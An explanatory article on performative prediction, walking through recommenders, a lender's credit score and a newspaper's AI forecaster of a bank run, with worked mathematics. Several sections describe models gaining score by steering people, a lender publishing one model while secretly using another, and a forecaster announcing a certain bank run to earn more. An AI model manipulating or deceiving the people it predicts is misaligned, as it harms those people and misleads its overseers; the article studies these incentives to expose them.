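# When learning systems gain by changing the people they predict

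## Two ways to get a better score

A video recommender is a program that chooses which videos a website shows each visitor. Many recommenders do this by predicting how likely the visitor is to click on each video. Suppose engineers score the program on how accurate those predictions are. The score can rise because the program has become better at working out what people like, or because the people have changed and become easier to predict.

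Most of machine learning leaves out the second possibility. The standard theory of learning from examples assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which the model cannot affect. That assumption is fair for a program that reads handwriting, but it fails for credit scores, traffic forecasts, election polls, recommendations and chat assistants, because people see the prediction, or are affected by a decision based on it, and then behave differently. This influence of a prediction on its own target is called performativity.

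A recommender's accuracy can rise without the program getting any better at predicting. In an invented example, a site has 100 viewers. The recommender predicts clicks correctly 95% of the time for the 50 regulars and 50% of the time for the 50 casual viewers, whose clicks follow no pattern it has found. Its overall accuracy is 72.5%. The site then fills up with videos that casual viewers dislike, and half of those viewers leave. Accuracy rises to 80%, although the recommender predicts each remaining person's clicks exactly as well as before. If the 25 who left had instead stayed and picked up the regulars' habits, accuracy would have risen to 83.75%.

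Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a model's input or outcome data caused by the model's own predictions or actions. The viewers who left caused covariate shift, a change in P(x), where x stands for the features that describe a user. The mix of users changed, while each kind of user behaved as before. The viewers who took on new habits caused concept shift, a change in P(y | x), the chance of outcome y (here a click) for a given kind of user. Krueger and colleagues give a realistic example of each. Inflammatory content may attract people with extreme views and alienate moderates, which changes the mix of users. Reading a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards, which presumably makes them more likely to click on such stories.

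Many data shifts are not caused by the model. A crash predictor trained on summer driving, for example, will do badly when it snows. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, make the same distinction in medicine. An ageing population changes a hospital's data from outside, while a warning that a patient may soon return can change the data by prompting follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. In that case, the shift the model causes can be the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues object to the recommender's shift because its designers wanted better predictions of the users they already had, but specified only that the system should be accurate, not how it should become so.

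In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with authority and reach would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts its history of the field with his argument. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a study of election polls, replied that a forecast can still be accurate after people have reacted to it. Let the outcome be y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published forecast and R describes how people respond to it. Suppose a candidate's vote share is 75% minus half of whatever share the forecast gives. A forecast of 60% then produces 45% and is wrong, but a forecast of 50% produces 50%. Such a fixed-point forecast always exists if R is continuous and both numbers lie between 0 and 1, because an unbroken curve from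 the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal. However, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the 1954 forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never find the right number. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a market under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

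### Stable and optimal models

Morgenstern and his critics considered a single forecast of an aggregate number. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and it usually cannot get every outcome exactly right, even when nobody reacts to its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted the mathematics to that case.

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let z = (x, y) be one data point, where x is a person's features and y is the outcome. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for model θ on that data point, so a lower loss means a better score. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from the distribution D.

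In ordinary learning, the data distribution D is fixed. Here a distribution map D(·) replaces it, assigning to each possible model θ the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying θ. The map covers both forms of shift, since features and outcomes may both respond to the model. The basic version has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data distribution, regardless of which models were deployed before it. This is a simplification, since last year's recommender presumably still has some effect on its audience, and later work has added memory to the framework.

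A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model can be the best in two different senses. A stable (performatively stable) model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. If θ_S is stable, no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). An optimal (performatively optimal) model has the lowest performative risk, which includes the model's effect on the data. If θ_O is optimal, no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)).

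The formulas for stability and optimality differ in one symbol. Stability compares candidate models on the same fixed data, while optimality evaluates each candidate on the data that would result from deploying it. The two notions coincide when nobody reacts to the model, and otherwise neither implies the other. An optimal model can even look like a mistake to the engineers who run it. Their data may show that another model would fit better, even though deploying that model would change the data and raise the loss. For a lender's credit score, simple arithmetic is enough to work out how far apart the stable and optimal models can be.

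Engineers can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it runs, fitting a new model to those data, and seeing whether the new model does any better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to certify because it requires a comparison with every other model on the data that each would have produced, which nobody has seen. Passing the stability check is also weaker evidence of a good model than it may seem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data agree with a model that helped to produce them.

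### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also found a simple way to separate the two routes to a better score. Let φ be the model now in use, and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation is true by construction, since the last term cancels the first. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the candidate's loss on today's data, which the current model φ produced. Learning means lowering this loss by fitting the current data better. The bracket is the candidate's loss on the data it will itself produce, minus its loss on today's data. Steering means making the bracket negative by moving the data to where loss is lower.

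On the invented site, the loss is the share of wrong click predictions, which is 27.5% for the current recommender. The table compares three possible replacements, under the assumption that the audience reacts only to the second and third.

| What the new recommender does | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a pattern in casual viewers' clicks and gets 65% of them right | 20% | 0 | 20% |
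| Drives half of the casual viewers away | 27.5% | −7.5 points | 20% |
| Gives half of the casual viewers the regulars' habits | 27.5% | −11.25 points | 16.25% |

The recommender that found a pattern and the one that lost a quarter of its audience have the same performative risk. The recommender that changed people's habits has a lower risk than either.

The steering term does not measure how much people have changed. If a recommender moved everyone from cooking videos to chess videos, and chess fans were exactly as predictable as cooking fans, the term would be zero. It can also be positive, as when a navigation service sends so many drivers down a quiet road that the road jams and the forecast fails. The split also depends on the baseline φ. Once a company has deployed a recommender that changes habits, the new habits are part of "today's data", and the next model's gain from them counts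 as learning.

### Retraining

In practice engineers deal with shifting data by fitting the model again. Retraining means refitting the model over and over to the data that its last version produced, as if those data were fixed. If θ_t is the model in use at round t, the next one is

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

A stable model is precisely one that this rule leaves unchanged. Whether retraining ever arrives at one depends on the loss and on the population. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under these conditions:

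- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters. It curves upward everywhere by at least some amount γ, like a bowl with no flat stretches, so the best fit is always one definite point.
- The loss is smooth. Changing the parameters or a data point changes the slope of the loss by at most β times the size of the change.
- The population reacts weakly enough. Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, and ε is smaller than γ/β. (The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into the other.)

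Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to at most about a thousandth of its starting value.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In their simplest example, a model outputs a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the number is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the number starts at 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining moves the number to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining moves the number back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The 1954 argument excluded this case because the response jumps over the diagonal without crossing it. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public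 schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold get extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

Farina and Perdomo got around the problem by letting the learner randomize among several models. In the example above, a forecaster who alternates evenly between 0.50 and 0.49 gets outcomes of 0 and 1 in turn. No single number would have beaten that pair on those outcomes by more than about 0.005 in average squared error, so the mixture is almost stable even though no stable model exists. They proved that such mixtures arise however strongly or abruptly people react, provided the learning method has "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves directly from the minimax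 theorem of game theory that stable mixtures exist. Finding a single stable model, however, can be computationally intractable when people react strongly, even if the loss is well behaved.

Retraining does not optimize for steering because it holds the data D(θ_t) constant while comparing candidates, so the steering term never enters the comparison. Among the three recommenders in the table, its choice is based only on the learning column, so it selects the one that found a pattern, at 20%, over the one that changes people's habits, at 27.5%. A procedure that minimized performative risk itself would select the one that changes people's habits.

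But a procedure that does not aim to influence people can still influence them a great deal. Hardt (2026) gives an example with watch time in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. A platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises the time people spend on them. Suppose the average watch time is q + b·h, where q is the watch time the video's quality would produce by itself, h is the prediction in use, and b is the strength of the feedback. Take a video with q = 1 minute and b = 0.8. If the first model predicts 1 minute, people watch for 1.8. The retrained model predicts 1.8, and people watch for 2.44. With further retraining, the prediction and the watch time both approach 5 minutes, where they stop changing because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. The model is then stable and its average prediction is exactly right, but four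 of the five minutes are an effect of the prediction itself.

Hardt's main result is more reassuring than this. If b is above 1, predictions grow without limit under plain retraining, but a large enough penalty on big predictions makes them converge to values proportional to quality, even when feedback is far stronger than quality. This result depends on b being the same for every video. Hardt's formulas also cover feedback that varies, and in that case predictions are no longer proportional to quality. Without a penalty, for example, a second video of the same quality with b = 0.5 would settle at 2 minutes, compared with 5 for the first.

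### Incentives without motives

Krueger and colleagues use the word "incentive" to refer to the score and the training process, without assuming that the recommender wants anything. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the training process would produce the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the model actually behaves that way.

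On the invented site, there is an incentive to change casual viewers' habits, since doing so would cut the error to 16.25%. Retraining keeps this incentive hidden. So does using a myopic learner, one trained only on the immediate result of each action, because the benefit of a changed audience arrives later. But suppose the company runs several recommenders on separate groups of viewers for a month, then replaces the worst with copies of the best. This is an outer loop, a process that selects or tunes learners by their results over a longer period than each learner optimizes for. Because the end-of-month score includes any gains from steering viewers, the outer loop can reveal the incentive even though nobody has changed the loss function. Experiments with a simulated news recommender support this.

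A model may not act on an incentive even when its training reveals it. Working out which videos change people's habits might be too hard for the model, it may have too little data, or it may find easier ways to improve its score. This makes field evidence hard to interpret. If a recommender doesn't change its audience's habits, its training may hide the incentive, or the model may not be capable enough yet, in which case a larger model with the same training would behave differently.

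Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people from having an incentive to keep them unchanged. If the engineers penalize the recommender whenever a viewer's tastes drift, it scores better by withholding a documentary that would have changed the viewer's mind for good reasons. People often change their views because of arguments and evidence, and the penalty gives the recommender an incentive to prevent this. With no incentive in either direction, a change in a viewer's tastes would not affect the recommender's score.

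A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them as a side effect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) say that removing the incentive is enough only where undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare the favourable case to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives rough handling. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be like this, since most people can think critically and are subject to many influences that pull in different directions, but they describe proving such robustness as an open challenge. Hardt's two videos give some reason for doubt, because people ended up watching one for two and a half times as long as the other even though nothing in the retraining rule favoured either.

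## A lender whose credit score affects repayment

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, so the forecast helps cause the default. Perdomo and colleagues opened with this example and used a biased coin to show how a stable model differs from an optimal one. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) recasts the coin example as a loan, and this section uses that version.

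Half of the applicants belong to a stronger group, X = +1, and half to a weaker group, X = −1. The lender predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θX, so its model has a single parameter θ, which sets how far apart it places the two groups. The true probability is

P(repay) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X

Without the model's influence, one group's repayment rate is μ above 50% and the other's is μ below, so the groups differ by 2μ. The strength of the feedback is ε. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. If the lender predicts 50% for everyone (θ = 0), 60% of the stronger group and 40% of the weaker group repay. For every ten percentage points that a group's prediction moves away from 50%, its repayment rate moves 2.5 points in the same direction.

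Squared loss measures the error in the lender's predictions. For each loan, it is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and the prediction.

### Deriving the two models

Write a for μ + εθ, so that the true probability of repayment is 1/2 + aX. The average squared loss then has two parts. One is the variance of the outcome, the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows the exact probability. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p the variance is p(1 − p), which here is (1/2 + a)(1/2 − a) = 1/4 − a² for both groups. The other part is the prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted and the true probability, which is (a − θ)². Together they give the performative risk:

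PR(θ) = (1/4 − a²) + (a − θ)²

To find the stable model, hold the data fixed, which means holding a fixed. Only the prediction error then depends on the candidate model, and the best candidate sets its θ equal to a. A stable model must satisfy this on the data it produces itself, so θ = μ + εθ, and

θ_S = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.1 / 0.75 ≈ 0.133

Retraining converges quickly. A lender that starts at θ = 0 sees the groups repay at rates of 60% and 40%, so it moves to θ = 0.1. The rates change to 62.5% and 37.5%, so it moves to 0.125, then to 0.131. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. The lender ends up predicting 63.3% and 36.7%, exactly the rates at which the groups repay. Its risk is then 0.2322.

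To find the optimal model, let a change along with θ. Putting a = μ + εθ into the performative risk and multiplying out gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This curve has a lowest point if ε is below one half. Its slope is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, which is zero at

θ_O = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

The optimal lender predicts repayment rates of 70% and 30% for the two groups, which actually repay at 65% and 35%. Both predictions are off by five percentage points, but the lender's risk is still lower, at 0.2300.

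### Where the gain comes from

The optimal model's risk consists of 0.2275 of outcome variance and 0.0025 of prediction error. The stable model's risk is 0.2322, all of it outcome variance. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one therefore increases the lender's prediction error, and lowers its total risk only because outcomes become less random. One group's repayment rate rises from 63.3% to 65% and the other's falls from 36.7% to 35%, and repayment is easier to predict when the rate is further from 50%.

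The lender gains from a small exaggeration because it removes more variance than it adds in prediction error. Raising θ by 0.01 above the stable value adds about 0.00006 of prediction error and removes about 0.00067 of variance. The error starts from zero and grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the variance at first falls in proportion to it. At the optimal θ, the error rises as fast as the variance falls.

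Splitting the risk into learning and steering terms leads to the same conclusion. With the stable model as the baseline, switching to θ = 0.2 raises the learning term from 0.2322 to 0.2367, because the new model fits the current data less well. The steering term is −0.0067, which more than offsets this increase.

This harms the weaker group. Under the optimal model, about 17 more of every 1,000 people in that group default than under the stable model, while about 17 more per 1,000 in the stronger group repay. The gap between the groups' repayment rates, which the stable model had already widened from 20 points to 26.7, grows to 30. Average repayment stays at 50% throughout, so a lender that tracked only its overall default rate would not see the change.

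With these numbers, the lender's saving is only about 1% of its risk, but it can be far larger where feedback is stronger. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructed a case in which the chance of a yes-or-no outcome is one percentage point above any prediction up to 50% and one point below any higher prediction. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning the outcome happens about as often as the forecasts imply. Yet this forecaster's loss is about 0.25, the worst any predictor can get in that population, while forecasting 0% or 100% gives a loss of only 0.01.

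If the outcome were loan repayment, predicting 100% would lead 99% of borrowers to repay, and predicting 0% would lead 99% to default. The two predictions would be equally good under squared loss. A forecaster of a single public event has the same incentive to make the outcome more certain, whether that makes the event more or less likely.

### When predictions defeat themselves

Feedback can also run the other way. A borrower who learns that a lender rates them poorly may take more care over payments, and one with an excellent score may relax. Some evidence for the first effect comes from a field experiment that Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran with over 400,000 clients of the student lender Sallie Mae, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research summarized in *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019). Some clients received quarterly emails reminding them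 that they could look up their FICO score, a widely used American credit score. Those clients were 0.7 percentage points less likely to have an account more than 30 days past due, and in a survey they were less likely to overestimate their scores. The experiment measured the effect of drawing attention to a score, not of receiving a lower one, so it doesn't give a value for ε.

Suppose ε = −0.25, so that raising a group's predicted repayment rate lowers its actual rate. The stable model is now θ = 0.1/1.25 = 0.08. It correctly predicts repayment rates of 58% and 42%, with a risk of 0.2436. The optimal model, θ = 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.067, has a risk of 0.2433. It predicts 56.7% and 43.3%, while the groups repay at 58.3% and 41.7%. A lender using the optimal model understates the difference between the groups because predicting a larger difference would make the groups behave more alike, and their repayment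 would be harder to predict.

The sign of ε determines whether the lender exaggerates or understates the difference between the groups, but in both cases the actual gap is wider under the optimal model than under the stable one. The ratio of the two gaps is 1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε), which is above 1 whether ε is positive or negative. An accuracy score is better when outcomes are more certain, and in this population outcomes become more certain when the groups move apart. The lender therefore misstates the difference in whichever direction widens the gap.

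### Publishing one model and using another

An honest lender has to compromise, since one number θ both influences the borrowers and predicts them. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues considered a lender that avoids the compromise by having two models. Borrowers see and react to a published model θ_D, while the lender makes its own predictions with a hidden model θ_M. They named this setup decoupled performative prediction. In the loan example the lender's risk becomes

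Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D)) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ_D)² + (μ + εθ_D − θ_M)²

At ε = 0.25, the optimal lender tells applicants 70% and 30%. If it keeps publishing those numbers but privately uses the correct 65% and 35%, the prediction error disappears and the risk drops from 0.2300 to 0.2275. More generally, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues proved that, for a strongly convex loss, a lender gains from a second, private model whenever the optimal model is not also stable.

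The lender can then publish a more extreme model, because the published model no longer has to predict accurately. The mathematical solution is θ_D = 1, the top of the range that Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues allowed, but the lender would have to tell the two groups that their chances of repaying are 150% and −50%. The most extreme model that yields valid probabilities is θ_D = 0.5. With it, the lender tells the stronger group that it is certain to repay and the weaker group that it is certain to default. Repayment moves to 72.5% and 27.5%. The lender predicts both rates exactly with θ_M = 0.225, and its risk is 0.199. The improvement over the honest optimum is almost fourteen times what the honest lender gained by moving from the stable model to the optimal one.

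Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues accept that a lender can deceive people only so much, since borrowers may notice and leave. They model this with a deception cost that grows with the distance between θ_D and θ_M. A lender can either cap the distance or add the cost to its loss as a penalty. The table includes a lender whose published and hidden predictions may differ by at most ten percentage points. In each pair of figures, the stronger group comes first.

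| Lender | Published prediction | Prediction used | Actual repayment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% / 36.7% | the same | 63.3% / 36.7% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% / 30% | the same | 65% / 35% | 0.2300 |
| Two models, at most ten points apart | 85% / 15% | 75% / 25% | 68.75% / 31.25% | 0.2188 |
| Two models, no limit on the difference | 100% / 0% | 72.5% / 27.5% | 72.5% / 27.5% | 0.1994 |

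The ten-point limit helps, but the lender still keeps more than a third of what it could gain from unlimited deception, and the weaker group still repays less often than under either honest model. A tighter limit would help more. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues proved that if published and hidden predictions differ by at most c on average, the gain from deception is at most c times a constant that depends on how steeply the loss changes with the prediction.

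The lender, however, chooses its own limit on deception. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues simulated the effect of such limits using *Give Me Some Credit*, a public data set of real loan applicants, with a small neural network as the lender's model. The simulated applicants adjusted their financial details to improve the score they were shown. The lender was more accurate with two models than with a single optimal one. Penalizing deception reduced that advantage, and a strong enough penalty made the lender less accurate than it would have been with the single optimal model. At penalties that kept the lender's performance acceptable, deception remained very high. A lender that sets its own penalty therefore has a reason to set it low, and borrowers can't check, because they never see the hidden model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues conclude that self-imposed limits do not protect users and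 that regulators should hold institutions accountable for deceptive disclosure. They also doubt that the threat of losing customers is enough, since people who need credit often have few alternatives.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but the size of the effect depends on an assumed population. The simulated applicants never compare the scores they saw with the decisions they received, and real applicants might. The trick also works only if scores affect repayment by changing what borrowers believe. In the bank example at the start of this section, the interest rate the borrower pays raises the risk of default. If the hidden model sets that rate, publishing a different score doesn't change that risk.

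Published scores do differ from the ones lenders use, although the known cases are less sinister than the model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, estimated in *Study Finds Credit Scores Used by Consumers and Lenders Can Differ* that about one in five consumers would probably receive a meaningfully different score from the one a lender would. It also ordered the credit bureaus TransUnion and Equifax to pay more than $17.6 million in restitution and $5.5 million in fines for deceiving consumers about the usefulness and cost of the scores they sold. The two companies profited by selling scores and subscriptions, and neither the study nor the order concerns an attempt to steer repayment.

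European law already addresses part of the problem. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company that had not properly explained an automated decision to a customer, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the legal site Mondaq, this covers any discrepancy between the customer's real profile and the one the company told her about. A lender with a hidden model would have to explain it, at least to customers who ask.

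### What a real lender would do differently

The example assumes that everyone borrows, that the lender sees every outcome, that each group stays the same size, and that repayment responds linearly to predictions, at the same rate in both groups. Real lenders reject some applicants and never learn whether those people would have repaid. Interest rates also affect who applies. In the lending model of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), higher rates drive away low-risk borrowers in particular, so the remaining pool becomes riskier even if no individual's behaviour changes.

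A bigger difference is that lenders want to make money. Kim and Perdomo (2022) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that the choice of loss can express very different goals. One loss rewards accuracy whether or not the outcomes are good, while another ignores the prediction and rewards good outcomes. Suppose the lender in the example wanted as many people as possible to repay and could set each group's prediction separately. With ε = 0.25, it would predict 100% for everyone, and repayment would be 72.5% in the stronger group and 52.5% in the weaker one. The accuracy-seeking lender pushed the weaker group's repayment down to 35%. A profit-seeking lender has mixed incentives, because a higher interest rate earns more from the people who repay but may cause more of the others to default.

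Some of the feedback may also be avoidable. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict the risk of default at each possible interest rate, so that the prediction includes the effect of the rate. They consider it harder to deal with applicants who change their financial behaviour to get a better score.

A real lender doesn't know ε. It can retrain without knowing ε, but it needs ε to calculate the optimal model and can't estimate it from data collected under a single model. At the stable model, the lender sees repayment rates of 63.3% and 36.7%, which fit μ = 0.1 with ε = 0.25 and μ = 0.133 with no feedback equally well. To tell these apart, the lender has to change its model or its terms and see how repayment changes.

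A large Mexican bank ran an experiment of this kind on its credit cards, randomly assigning cardholders to annual interest rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 144,000 cardholders in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Over the same 18 months, losing a job raised default about seven times as much as the rate cut lowered it. High rates therefore did cause default on this card, but the effect was modest, and there was none among the newest borrowers, who defaulted most and where a lender would most expect it.

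Experts had expected a much larger fall. Regulators at Mexico's central bank predicted an average fall of 8.6 points, and forecasters on an academic prediction platform predicted 5. In the loan example, overestimating the effect in this way raises the lender's risk. Suppose the lender knows that μ = 0.1 but has to guess ε, whose true value is 0.25. If it guesses above about 0.31, the model it believes to be optimal has a higher risk than the stable model it could have reached by retraining. If it guesses 0.4, it sets θ = 0.5 and its risk is 0.275, which is worse than predicting 50% for everyone.

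## A public forecaster paid for accuracy

A public forecaster gives everyone the same number, whereas a lender's prediction usually stays between the lender and one applicant. Whoever pays the forecaster wants that number to match what the forecaster believes, and usually pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the forecast and the outcome. Under a proper rule, no report earns more on average than an honest one, as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less.

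Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. Let p be the announced probability of an event.

- The quadratic score pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. This is 1 minus twice the squared loss from the lending example.
- The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, which is ln p or ln(1 − p). Training a language model to predict the next word maximizes this score.

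If the event's actual probability is q, the expected quadratic score is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(q − p)²

A forecaster who cannot change q does best by announcing p = q, which removes the last term. The forecaster then earns 1 − 2q(1 − q), which depends on the event: 0.5 for a coin toss, 0.82 for an event with a 90% chance, and 1 for a certainty.

Every strictly proper scoring rule has some version of this feature. For any fixed announcement, the expected score plotted against q is a straight line. An honest forecaster's expected score, G(q), is the height of the highest line at each q. The upper edge of these lines curves upward, so G is highest at q = 0 or q = 1, where the outcome is certain. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, G is lowest at 50% and rises in both directions. This matters only if the forecaster can influence q.

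### The bank run

Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave this example a formula. If the newspaper announces p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

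Announcing 30% produces a 24.6% chance of a run, so the forecast is wrong. The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so announcing any of these produces a chance of a run equal to the number announced. These are the fixed-point forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues use them as their standard of honesty because the forecaster still believes the number after announcing it.

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
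|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 | −∞ |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic score, the forecaster earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. At p = 1 the product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so the chance of a run is 94.6%. The rule pays 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The forecaster earns less by announcing a low probability, because no low announcement brings the risk of a run below about 8%.

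The forecaster could have earned 0.82 by honestly announcing 10%, and the bank would probably have survived. Announcing 100% earns 0.072 more and almost certainly causes the bank to fail. Because that announcement is off by only 5.4 percentage points, a newspaper checking its forecaster's record would find the forecaster slightly overconfident and usually right.

The logarithmic score rules out an announcement of exactly 100%. Even after that announcement, there is a 5.4% chance of no run, and the forecaster would then have given zero probability to what happened. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so nothing earned in the other 94.6% of cases can make up for it. The best announcement under this rule is about 97.3%, which makes a run 93.7% likely, only 0.9 percentage points less than an announcement of 100% would.

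### How far the best report is from the truth

Raising p slightly changes the expected score in two ways. It changes the forecast's accuracy, which contributes g′(p)(f(p) − p), where g is the slope of G and g′ is the rate at which that slope changes. It also changes how certain the outcome is, which contributes f′(p)g(p), where f′(p) is the number of points by which the actual probability moves when the announcement moves by one. At the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, the two contributions cancel:

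p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p)

The left side is the forecast's error. For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 1/2. The optimal lender fits this formula. It gave the stronger group a forecast of 70%, which is 20 points above 50%, and its influence was 0.25. Multiplying the two gives 5 points, the amount by which it exaggerated.

An honest report has no error, so it can be the best one only if the right side is zero. This requires either that the public's reaction is exactly flat at that point or that the honest forecast is at the minimum of G, which is 50% for a symmetric rule. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the public's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the probability is zero that any honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is also the best-scoring one. Honesty can fail to score best even when the forecast influences the public only weakly.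 For every strictly proper rule and every such honest forecast, they constructed a public that reacts by less than one percentage point for each point the forecast moves, and for which that forecast is the only honest one but a different report scores better.

"Almost never honest" is a weaker complaint than it sounds, since a forecast that is off by a hundredth of a point counts as dishonest. The size of the error matters more, and Oesterheld and colleagues bounded it for any number of outcomes:

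‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · L_G / γ

Here p and f(p) are lists of probabilities, one for each outcome, and the bars mean straight-line distance. L_f is the most that the actual probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast, L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is the smallest curvature of G. For a yes-or-no event, the bound for the quadratic score is half of L_f. If each point of change in the forecast can move the actual probability by at most a quarter of a point, the forecaster will misstate that probability by at most 12.5 points. In the same case, the limit for the logarithmic score is about 5.6 points. If L_f is below 1, the distance between the best report and the single honest forecast is at most the bound divided by 1 − L_f.

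In simulations with a yes-or-no event and a public that responded linearly to the forecast, the worst cases reached these bounds for influence up to one half. So the bounds are no looser than they need to be, at least in that simple setting.

### Choosing a different rule

With two outcomes, a rule whose curvature is large compared with its slope keeps the error small. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′(p) = K·g(p), so the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere. By the error formula, the error is then at most L_f/K, which approaches zero as K grows.

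The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. Suppose the public moves by at most half a point for each point the forecast moves, and the newspaper wants forecasts accurate to within one percentage point. That requires K = 50. The same misstatement then costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 72 billion times as much at 75% as at 25%. A human forecaster would have almost no money at stake on some questions and a fortune on others. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI system trained this way might become much worse at forecasting the probabilities where little is at stake. They also proved that under any rule that guarantees a small error, exponential or not, the unevenness of the stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

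The tuned rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference among honest forecasts. With g(p) = e^(Kp), G increases as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%, so the best report on the bank is close to 90%. The mirror image of the rule would favour a report close to 10%. A newspaper that preferred one outcome could choose the rule that favours it, but it would then be paying its forecaster to help bring that outcome about.

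For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every public with a given strength of influence. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G forms a bowl above it. A forecaster can slide a report along one of the bowl's contour lines. How much the forecaster's score falls as a result depends on how sharply the contour bends, and a contour that encloses a sizeable part of the triangle cannot bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues built a public that responds to such a slide by moving the outcome uphill, where forecasts score better, so the forecaster gains from the slide whatever the rule.

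However, the error they prove unavoidable is small. For weak influence, it is about 1.3% of L_f, so the theorem still allows a rule that would be good enough in practice.

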